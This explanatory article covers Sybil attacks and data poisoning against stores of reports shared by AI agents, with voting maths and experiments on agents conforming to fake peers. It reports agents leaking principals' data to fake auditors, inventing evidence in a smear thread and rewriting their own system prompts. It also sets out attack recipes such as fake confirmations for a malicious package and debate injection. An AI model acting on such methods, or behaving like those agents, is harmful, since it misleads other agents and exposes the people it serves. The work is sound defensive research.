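# Sybil attacks and data poisoning in networks of shared AI agent reports

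## What are shared agent reports, and how can they be corrupted?

A shared agent report is a claim about the world that one AI agent makes available to others, such as that a road is closed, a software interface has changed, or a seller took the money and delivered nothing. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages with little human direction. Agents post their reports and read those of others in a shared store, such as a database, forum or message board. Anyone who can fill the store with false reports can steer the agents that rely on it. One way to do this is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to gain influence. Another is data poisoning, in which someone places false or manipulated content where a system will learn from it or look it up.

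Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes this loop as planning a step, acting through the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. Since each outcome feeds the next plan, a false report can lead to wrong actions as well as wrong text, such as sending a van down the wrong road or a payment to the wrong account, possibly before anyone has checked.

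An agent acts on behalf of a principal, a person or an organisation, and makes its reports under an identity, which may be an account, a key or a name. One principal may hold many identities. Security researchers examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found more than 1.5 million agents but could establish only about 17,000 human principals, roughly 88 agents for each. Reid and colleagues treat the gap as some evidence of fabricated identities, though it could also reflect owners who openly run many agents. In either case, the number of agents making a claim doesn't reliably show how many people are behind it.

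### Why agents pool what they learn

A single agent sees very little, and finding things out takes time and computing power, so agents can benefit from each other's reports. For example, a coding agent might spend an hour on failed attempts before discovering that a payment library has renamed a function. If it posts the fix, the next thousand agents can use it instead of repeating the search. Mozilla.ai's cq, a shared store for coding agents, is based on this idea. A purchasing agent about to pay an unfamiliar supplier can look up the supplier's reputation, a score that summarises past conduct or other customers' ratings. If a delivery van's agent reports floodwater on a bridge, vans ten kilometres behind can change route before they reach it.

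These reports differ in how easily a reader can check them. A reader can test the fix in seconds by running the code. Checking the bridge means driving to it, which defeats the purpose of the report. A buyer usually can't check whether a supplier cheated somebody else last month, and has to rely on testimony.

### The path of a report

The flooded bridge shows the stages that a report passes through.

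1. Observation. The first van's camera shows water across the road, and the agent turns the image into a claim: Mill Bridge closed, 08:10.
2. Posting. The agent writes the claim to the shared store under its identity, ideally with its provenance, the record of where the report came from and how it has travelled since.
3. Confirmation. Other agents endorse the claim or dispute it. A second van that reaches the bridge contributes an observation of its own. An agent that has only read the entry and repeats it contributes nothing new, yet a simple counter goes up by one in both cases.
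4. Aggregation. Some method, the aggregation rule, turns the reports into one conclusion. It might treat the bridge as closed when more than half of the past hour's reports have it closed.
5. Action. A third van's agent reads the conclusion and takes the detour.

Here, an agent "believes" a report when it acts as though the report were true, whether or not anything more goes on inside the model.

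Reports can also feed into later reports. The third van's agent may log the bridge as closed only because it read that it was, so the claim can gain support for hours without anyone checking the bridge again. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of spread through market and reputation signals, where each agent's action becomes part of the signal that the next one reads.

### Four ways the pool goes wrong

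False identities corrupt shared reports by making one party look like many. Reid and colleagues work through the case of an agent that gains a good reputation without earning it by registering many further identities (each one a Sybil identity), which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. A buyer's agent that consults the reputation pool then finds a widely used counterparty with endorsements from what look like independent customers. The credentials may all be genuine. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for holding autonomous agents accountable, includes a swarm of individually valid agent identities, and inspecting them one at a time may not reveal that they share a principal. Road data has the same weakness. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points to attacks on navigation apps in which fake "ghost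 riders" fed in traffic data to herd real drivers into a single chokepoint.

A pool's exposure to Sybil attacks depends on who may join. A company that runs every agent in its own system can count them. Reid and colleagues observe that on the open internet, there may be no party with the authority to issue identities. Commercial platforms can register their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer.

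A single source can do damage on its own if readers look up its entries and take them as fact. Many agents use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents before answering and add the best matches to the model's input. An attacker poisons the collection by getting a fabricated document into it, and may not need to break in to do so. Franklin and colleagues mention that an attacker could publish on public websites that automated collectors visit, or upload a file to a company wiki that the agent indexes.

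Sometimes the planted text contains an instruction as well as, or instead of, a false claim. If an agent wrongly treats that text as a command, the attack is a prompt injection. Reid and colleagues recommend, among other controls, stripping or quarantining anything in a tool's output that looks like an instruction. That may stop an injected command, but it will let through a plain statement that the bridge is open.

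An attacker can also take control of an honest principal's agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as vulnerable extensions of their principals that can be manipulated into doing things the principals would not want. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a test of web-browsing agents in which simple injections partly took over the agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though the attackers achieved their full goals much less often. Partial control may be enough for an attacker who wants only one false report.

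The threat model of *SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for agents, distinguishes such compromised agents from agents that an attacker has registered. It also covers an attacker's agent that gives its keys and access tokens to another agent, which can then operate under the same identity. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker who poses as a veteran agent can insert made-up experiences into a team's shared record, and the rest of the team will trust them. Limiting each person to one identity does little to stop these attacks, because they use a real identity that the store properly admitted.

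Finally, reports can be corrupted without malice. An agent may misread an error message or invent a detail, then post it in good faith. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues suggests that relaying can add further errors. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. The older GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, answering the questions from the new text after each round. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Both models are several generations old, and rewriting an article for teenagers or in a humorous tone leaves more room for error than copying "bridge closed", so the size of the drop probably does not carry over to current agents. But a relaying agent still passes on whatever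 errors it received and may add its own.

Agents that share an underlying model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten honest agents may confirm the same misreading. To a reader, this looks much like a Sybil attack, because the agreement between the ten identities has a single cause.

### How false identities and false content combine

Imagine a store of fixes that coding agents search by error message. It shows a fix only if the fix has at least three confirmations from identities other than the poster's, and it lists the most confirmed fixes first. For one common error, the correct fix has five confirmations. An attacker wants agents to install a malicious software package instead.

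The attacker needs both a post presenting the package as a fix and other identities to confirm it, because an entry with no confirmations stays hidden. If the attacker registers seven identities, posts the false fix under one of them and confirms it with the other six, the entry passes the threshold of three confirmations and outranks the correct fix, which has five.

The attack is harder to undo if the malicious package fixes the error while also copying passwords in the background. Honest agents install it, see the error disappear and add their own confirmations. Once six of them have done so, the false fix stays on top even if the store's operator finds and removes all six false confirmations. The attacker needs the Sybil identities only to get the entry in front of honest agents.

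### What the attacker can do, and what it is for

The attacker to keep in mind is an outsider with some money and patience but no special access to the store.

- It can create as many identities as it can afford. If an attack takes *s* identities and each costs *c*, the bill is *s* × *c*: the seven in the example cost seven cents at a cent apiece and $140 at $20 apiece. The attacker can also let identities age, posting true and useful reports for months before the one that matters.
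- It can read whatever an ordinary participant can read. That includes the reports, the confirmation counts and, where the operator publishes it, the aggregation rule. An attacker who knows the rule can work out beforehand how many identities to buy.
- It can write reports and confirmations under its own identities, and they may be true, false or different for different readers. It can also write web pages and documents that honest agents will come across, and through these it may capture some of them.

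This attacker cannot edit or delete other participants' entries, forge their cryptographic signatures or change the store's software. Someone who controls the database does not need Sybil identities. *SAGA* similarly assumes that the registries of users and agents are safe from tampering.

The attacker may want to spread a false belief, as in the coding example, or to suppress a true warning. Suppressing a warning can be easier, because enough noise can bury it without anyone having to refute it. In the reputation case that Reid and colleagues describe, the fabricated crowd drowns out a real customer's complaint. Hammond and colleagues point to the same tactic among people and bots on social media, where "brigading" means ganging up to vote down or obstruct harmless content.

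An attacker may also want to make the pool unusable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a crude way to do this, in which masses of agents exhaust a service's storage and bandwidth until legitimate users cannot reach it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a subtler one, in which false reports of obstacles and broken tools make a team of agents replan over and over. False reports can achieve this goal even if each one is soon detected. If enough entries are false, a sensible reader stops consulting the pool, and the true reports go unused too.

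### The name, and the warnings about AI agents

The name "Sybil attack" comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed her with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name in or before 2002. Earlier writers on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with each other directly, had used "pseudospoofing", a term from the Cypherpunks mailing list. The newer name became more common after Douceur described the problem for such networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). These networks guard against faulty or hostile computers through redundancy, for instance by keeping copies of a file on several machines. This protection fails if one party secretly runs most of those machines, and Douceur proved that a network without a central authority can rule this out only under unrealistic conditions.

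Concern about AI agents in particular is recent. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warned of swarm attacks by many coordinated agents and of agents that secretly poison the data others learn from. Later that year, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argued that network effects can spread poisoned data rapidly, and that colluding agents can manipulate reputation systems and dominate votes. In 2026, Franklin and colleagues catalogued both kinds of attack, listing the poisoning of retrieval collections as a trap for an agent's memory and Sybil attacks as a trap for groups of agents.

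It is less clear how much of this has already happened. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap in the catalogue has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper itself reports a good deal of experimental work on poisoned retrieval, but it places Sybil attacks in a class that it calls more theoretical. It predicts that this danger will grow as agents become numerous enough to depend on one another.

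## How many false reports does it take to mislead a network?

An attacker usually needs fewer false reports than there are honest ones, because honest agents make mistakes and each mistake counts in the attacker's favor. How many fewer depends mostly on the aggregation rule.

### Outvoting the honest agents

Suppose the water has gone down and Mill Bridge is open again. Eleven honest agents report on it. Each is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the store takes a majority vote. The probability that exactly *k* of the eleven are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of eleven. The majority is right when at least six agents are, so the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven add up:

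0.039 + 0.111 + 0.221 + 0.295 + 0.236 + 0.086 = 0.988

When agents are each wrong one time in five, their vote is wrong about one time in 86, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the theorem's modern form, which is that if voters are independent and better than chance, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

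Suppose an attacker adds four Sybil identities, or "fakes", that all report the bridge closed. There are now fifteen votes, so a correct majority needs eight, all from honest agents. This removes the first two terms of the sum and leaves an 83.9% probability of a correct majority. Adding more fakes removes more terms and lowers the probability further.

| Fakes | Correct reports needed | Truth wins | Tie | Falsehood wins |
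|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 11 | 98.8% | – | 1.2% |
| 4 | 8 of 15 | 83.9% | – | 16.1% |
| 7 | 10 of 18 | 32.2% | 29.5% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 10 of 19 | 32.2% | – | 67.8% |
| 11 | 12 of 22 | 0% | 8.6% | 91.4% |

Honest reporters can never outvote eleven fakes, because the vote is tied even if every honest report is correct. Ties can also help a smaller number of fakes. If a tie leaves the old entry in place, and that entry lists the bridge as closed, seven fakes keep it listed as closed about two times in three.

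An honest agent that is right 80% of the time adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes to the true answer's lead. Eleven honest agents therefore give it an average lead of 6.6 votes, which seven fakes would erase. A thousand give it an average lead of 600, so the attacker needs about 600 fakes, or 37.5% of all the identities voting. These would cost $6 at one cent each or $12,000 at $20 each. If the thousand honest agents are right only 60% of the time, about 200 fakes are enough.

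Honest agents count in this calculation only if they report on the question at hand. A network with a million members may hold only three reports about a particular bridge. Three honest agents would normally get the answer right 89.6% of the time, but two fakes lower that to 51.2%, because all three honest agents must then be right.

### Averages and medians

Some reports are numbers, such as the delay at the bridge in minutes. Suppose nine honest agents report 10 minutes and one fake agent reports 1,000. The mean is (9 × 10 + 1,000) / 10 = 109 minutes. The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, is still 10.

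Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of reports an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. A single report can push a mean that far, however many honest reports there are, while a median requires half of all reports.

Even below a median's breakdown point, false reports can move it within the range of the honest reports. If nine honest agents report 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14 minutes, the median is 10. Four fakes reporting 1,000 move it to 12. If the detour takes 11 minutes, that is enough to send every van on the detour.

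This also explains why the bridge vote flips at 37.5% rather than 50%. With "closed" as 0 and "open" as 1, a majority vote is a median. Some honest agents have wrongly reported 0, so the false answer is already within the honest range, and the attacker only has to move the median to 0.

### Counting witnesses

A reader can also use Bayes' rule to update its odds with each report. A witness with accuracy 0.8 is four times as likely to report the bridge closed when it is closed (0.8) as when it is open (0.2), so each such report multiplies the odds by four. If the odds start even, five such reports raise them to 4, 16, 64, 256 and then 1,024 to 1 that the bridge is closed. Sasahara and colleagues give an equivalent formula, in which a unanimous panel of *K* independent advisers, each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, is right with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)ᴷ). For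 the five witnesses here, that probability is 99.9%.

The multiplication is valid only if the five witnesses are independent. If one attacker wrote all five reports and would have written them whatever the state of the bridge, they are not evidence, and the odds should stay even.

If a more careful reader gives a 1% chance that all five reports come from such an attacker, the reports multiply its odds by about 32 instead of 1,024. At a 10% chance, they multiply its odds by about 4, the same as one honest witness would.

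More witnesses don't necessarily help this reader. With the 1% suspicion, the multiplier peaks at about 36 for four unanimous witnesses and falls to about 2 for twenty. Twenty independent witnesses, each 80% accurate, would all be right only about 1% of the time, so when all twenty agree, an attack is nearly as likely an explanation as the truth.

A store could watch for panels of advisers that agree too often. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be right and at least two wrong in about 61% of cases. If real panels split this way less often, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, their members are probably not independent. However, an attacker who knows about the test can have a few of its fakes dissent.

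### Agreement among participants that may lie

So far, we have assumed that all agents see the same reports. When agents message each other directly, or each keep their own copy of the store, an attacker can tell one agent that the bridge is open and another that it is closed. The honest agents may then reach different conclusions even if they all use the same rule.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when honest participants can still settle on a common decision. They described generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. The traitors represent Byzantine participants, which may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so a group needs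 *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors.

The smallest case, with one traitor, explains the threshold. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who tell each other what they received. The first received "attack", but the second reports "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent different orders, and the first can't tell which. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant gets at least two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they exchange what they received and take the majority of the same three messages.

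By this threshold, eleven honest agents can tolerate five Byzantine participants (16 = 3 × 5 + 1), but not six. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit because a lieutenant can no longer misquote the commander. In both cases, the honest participants are guaranteed to agree with each other, but they may all agree that an open bridge is closed if the first camera mistakenly showed it as closed.

The threshold also holds only if *n* and *f* count distinct participants. Each general is one known person, so a traitor counts only once. On an open network, one attacker can break the limit for eleven honest agents by registering six identities. Signatures don't prevent this, because each Sybil identity can have its own valid key. Douceur pointed out this gap in 2002.

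### Working out whom to believe

A majority vote gives careless and careful agents equal weight. One remedy is to estimate each agent's reliability from the reports themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. For yes-or-no questions, the method works roughly as follows.

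1. Guess the answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each participant against those guesses: how often it says yes when the answer is yes, and no when the answer is no.
3. Work out the answers again with Bayes' rule, so that reliable participants count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Such methods belong to a wider family called "truth discovery", and some methods in that family handle numbers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe one that alternates between two formulas. The first estimates each item's value as a weighted average of the reported values. The second sets each worker's weight to the logarithm of the ratio of all workers' total distance from the estimates to that worker's own distance. A worker who often strays from the consensus therefore gets little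 weight.

These methods cope well with a few clumsy attackers. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that malicious workers who always contradict the majority get low reliability scores and soon have almost no influence. But the scores measure agreement with the group, so attackers who control the group's answer can also control the scores.

If twelve fakes give the same false answer to every question, they outvote the eleven honest agents every time in step 1. In step 2, the fakes score 100%, while the honest agents, who are right 80% of the time, score only 20% because they are compared with the false answers. Step 3 therefore treats an honest agent's report of "open" as four-to-one evidence that the bridge is closed, so each true report adds support to the false answer.

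Running the method for longer won't reveal which group is right, because eleven mostly truthful agents and twelve liars produce the same pattern of answers as eleven mostly mistaken agents and twelve truth-tellers. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that crowdsourcing is more exposed to poisoning than ordinary machine learning partly because it has no labelled examples to learn from. Even a few independently checked answers could be enough to tell the two cases apart.

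A smaller group can succeed by hiding. Miao and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious workers agree with everyone else on questions they couldn't swing and lie only on close ones. Suppose each fake in the bridge example has matched the group's answer on 99 of 100 earlier questions, so the method estimates its accuracy at 0.99, compared with 0.8 for an honest agent. Bayes' rule weights a report by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for a fake and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 for an honest agent. One fake therefore outweighs three honest agents. With three fakes, the correct answer wins only if all eleven honest agents are right, which happens 8.6% of the time, compared with an 83.9% chance of winning in a plain majority vote.

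Fang and colleagues tested optimised attacks on real data. In one dataset, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. When 10% of workers were malicious, the average error of the estimates rose to about 94 points. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker sees all the honest ratings before choosing its own, as it could in a public store.

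In one of their defences, the server splits an item's workers into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. This reduced the errors substantially. But an extreme value can spoil a group's average, so the defence fails once fakes have got into half of the groups, much as an ordinary median fails once half of its values are fake.

### When honest agents make the same mistakes

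All these sums have assumed that honest agents err independently. Agents that run on the same model often don't. Let *r* be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if one agent's mistakes say nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. Then *n* reports are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey sampling. If every two reports have correlation *r*, the variance of the average of *n* reports is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent, so the effective number of reports is *n* divided by that factor. With 1,000 reports and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many reports arrive. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as only about ten independent ones.

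Measured correlations for copies of a single model are much higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on estimation questions, in teams of up to 30 copies. The errors of two copies of the same model correlated at 0.906, so a team of 30 was worth about 1.1 independent agents. Pooling 30 answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have cut it by at least 74%. When the copies debated, their answers converged, which would have looked to an observer like growing confirmation. The spread of the answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same.

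These models were fairly small, but a larger one can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is no longer a current model. When at least 80% of its 50 answers to a question were the same, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them helps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of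 the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran a larger panel of 32 models on similar tasks and still got only about two effective votes when they counted right and wrong answers. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method on the nine judges. It did slightly worse than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another.

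People's errors seem to be more independent than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

When a second model checks a report, its accuracy may matter more than whether it comes from a different developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a given one is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, both models would be fooled 1% of the time if their errors were independent, 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of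 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. But the actual rate of shared errors differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and it was slightly higher across families when they read the activity another way.

However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the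 best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

If agents make the same mistake many times, it can pass a shared store's confirmation threshold without any attacker. Different mistakes are spread over many answers, so none gets much support.

Even the average correlation can understate the danger. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems, so no way of voting among them could have recovered the correct answers. That share, 5.2%, was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

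None of these experiments measured agents that report from the field. Each model got the same question, usually in the same words, whereas agents in two vans that cross a bridge an hour apart work from different pictures. The agents' errors are probably less correlated, unless something about the scene itself misleads the model. A hundred agents that read the same web page are likely to make highly correlated errors.

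Shared errors also change what an attacker should do. Suppose all eleven honest agents at the bridge run the same model and always err together. Their majority vote is then right 80% of the time instead of 98.8%, but whenever it is right, all eleven agree, so ten fakes cannot outvote them. An attacker would find it easier to cause the model itself to err, for example with a false "road closed" sign. If the sign misleads one agent, it probably misleads the other ten, and the store receives eleven false reports from genuine identities.

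## Do language-model agents believe a group of fake witnesses?

Many language-model agents do, but how often depends heavily on the model and the question. A language model reads the reports as text instead of applying a fixed voting rule, so researchers can't calculate how many false reports it would take to mislead it. They have to test how it responds when several reports agree.

### Three fake auditors

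The test closest to a real Sybil attack took place on a live platform inside Microsoft. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes more than 100 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, each acting for a human principal. The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted each other's posts up or down. A low score cut an agent off from some tools. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the researchers attacked.

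In one test, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names through the ordinary sign-up. Each agent wrote to a victim about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as co-auditors who could confirm the story, so a victim that checked with them was asking the attacker.

Many agents complied, but others refused, one on the grounds that "a chorus is not a credential". One agent that complied received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation and the message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else.

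Microsoft Research gives no figure more exact than "many", with no overall success rate or results by model. It also doesn't report how agents responded when a single fake auditor made the same request, so the effect of adding the second and third is unknown. Some of these agents might have told anyone who asked. In another test on the same platform, an agent gave its principal's medical schedule and emergency contact to a single peer that had introduced itself as an "onboarding buddy".

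### One planted claim, 299 comments

The researchers also started a smear campaign. They manipulated one agent, called Bob in the write-up, into posting that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. Bob wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents wrote an average of fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

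This attack needed no Sybil identities because real agents acted as the false witnesses. Invented details are also harder to discount than repetition. A store could detect that ten agents had copied the sentence "Mill Bridge is closed" and count it once, but if each agent made up its own description of the water, their reports would look like ten separate observations. Microsoft Research doesn't say how many agents it nudged, so it is unclear how many joined in spontaneously.

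Relaying can also hide where a claim began. The "onboarding buddy" was an honest agent that had turned a short instruction from the attacker into its own friendly questionnaire, and nothing in the questionnaire pointed back to the attacker.

Caution spread through the platform too. A few agents began to warn others about suspicious content without explicit instructions. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but an agent that refuses because a popular post recommends it is still following the crowd, and an attacker could try to promote a manifesto too.

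### Why checking with peers can backfire

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller and looser exercise, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes as attackers. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* puts the number of agents at six. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run commands on their own machines. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, agents that were vulnerable to someone using a false identity, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. These case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

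In a summary also titled *Agents of Chaos*, Aktagon (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have compromised a Discord account. Two agents each judged the approach to be fraudulent and then reinforced each other's conclusion. Their check was circular because both relied on the account that the attacker claimed to control. They may have been right, but they could not have detected a real compromise this way, since an attacker who held the account could have sent the same reassurance.

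The victims of the fake auditors made a similar mistake. An agent that would refuse one unsupported request may accept it after two confirmations. This is sensible if the confirmations are independent, but here the sender chose the witnesses. Suppose a platform has 100 honest agents and three fakes, and one of the fakes writes to an honest agent. If the victim picks a referee at random from the other 101 agents, the chance of picking a fake is about 2% (2 in 101), but the sender can raise it to 100% by naming another fake as the referee.

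A rule such as "act only on three matching sources" therefore stops a lone liar but not an attacker with three identities. It also leaves the agent more exposed than one that ignores its peers on such matters and asks its principal. A referee picked at random would probably know nothing about an audit. A check is useful only if it reaches someone who is in a position to know and whom the attacker doesn't control.

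### Overturning a correct answer

Controlled experiments can measure what Microsoft Research's account leaves out. Most of them adapt a 1951 study in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people a simple question after everyone else in a group had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about 32% of the time. In the version for language models, the model answers first alone and then again after reading what its "peers" said. These peers are usually lines of text in the prompt, which makes them the easiest possible Sybil identities to create.

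Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran this experiment on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options). The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

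| What the peers do | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer is wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most are wrong, one is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four agree on a wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four agree and claim to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four agree and give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

One fake witness accounted for a large part of the effect, and adding three more raised the rate at which models abandoned correct answers by half or more. Fake witnesses were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

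Models gave way most where they had no means of checking the answer. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their conformity was −0.92, so they conformed less in subjects they knew well. On SimpleQA, they gave up answers that were numbers (77.5%) more readily than answers that were people's names (59.8%). A report that Mill Bridge is closed resembles a SimpleQA fact, since an agent can't work out by reasoning whether the bridge is closed. The reader of a shared store may be even easier to persuade than these models were, because it often has no answer of its own to begin with.

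Yet switching isn't always a mistake. An agent that never switched would resist every Sybil attack, but it would also learn nothing from the pool. If an agent and its four peers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, four contrary reports outweigh the agent's own answer by 64 to 1, so it should switch.

Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often models that first answered wrongly accepted a correct answer from unanimous peers. They tried five prompts that were meant to reduce conformity but still required an immediate answer. Every prompt that significantly improved resistance to wrong peers also made models less likely to accept correct ones. The best of the previously published prompts raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered acceptance of correct answers by 15.3. Asking models to reason step by step before answering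 raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6, but only in the MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer.

Models also respond to who the peers appear to be. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without any labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless groups had an effect. When the model was told it was in Group Blue and the peers were in Group Green, the rate was only 4.2%. If a store lets participants describe themselves, an attacker can choose the more persuasive label.

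Evidence on whether an honest dissenter helps is mixed. Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed less when one peer gave the right answer, as the table shows. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter from the same group as the wrong majority made no clear difference. When the majority shared the model's label and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. A true report from an outsider may therefore make a model more likely to go along with a lie told by insiders, though asking the models to reason first removed most of these group effects.

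A displayed number can also influence models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which signs of popularity swayed models that were judging answers or recommending products. The confirmation count in a shared store is one such sign. The same review cites a finding by Qu and colleagues that wrong peers harmed models' answers more than right peers improved them.

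### Fake voices in a debate

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker controls one of four debaters. The attacker planted text in the material this agent read, which made its reply look like the work of several debaters who all supported the same wrong answer, with high confidence and impressive credentials.

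After three rounds, the group's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 26.67% on one set of maths problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a set about logical fallacies. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each set may have had only about 15 questions.

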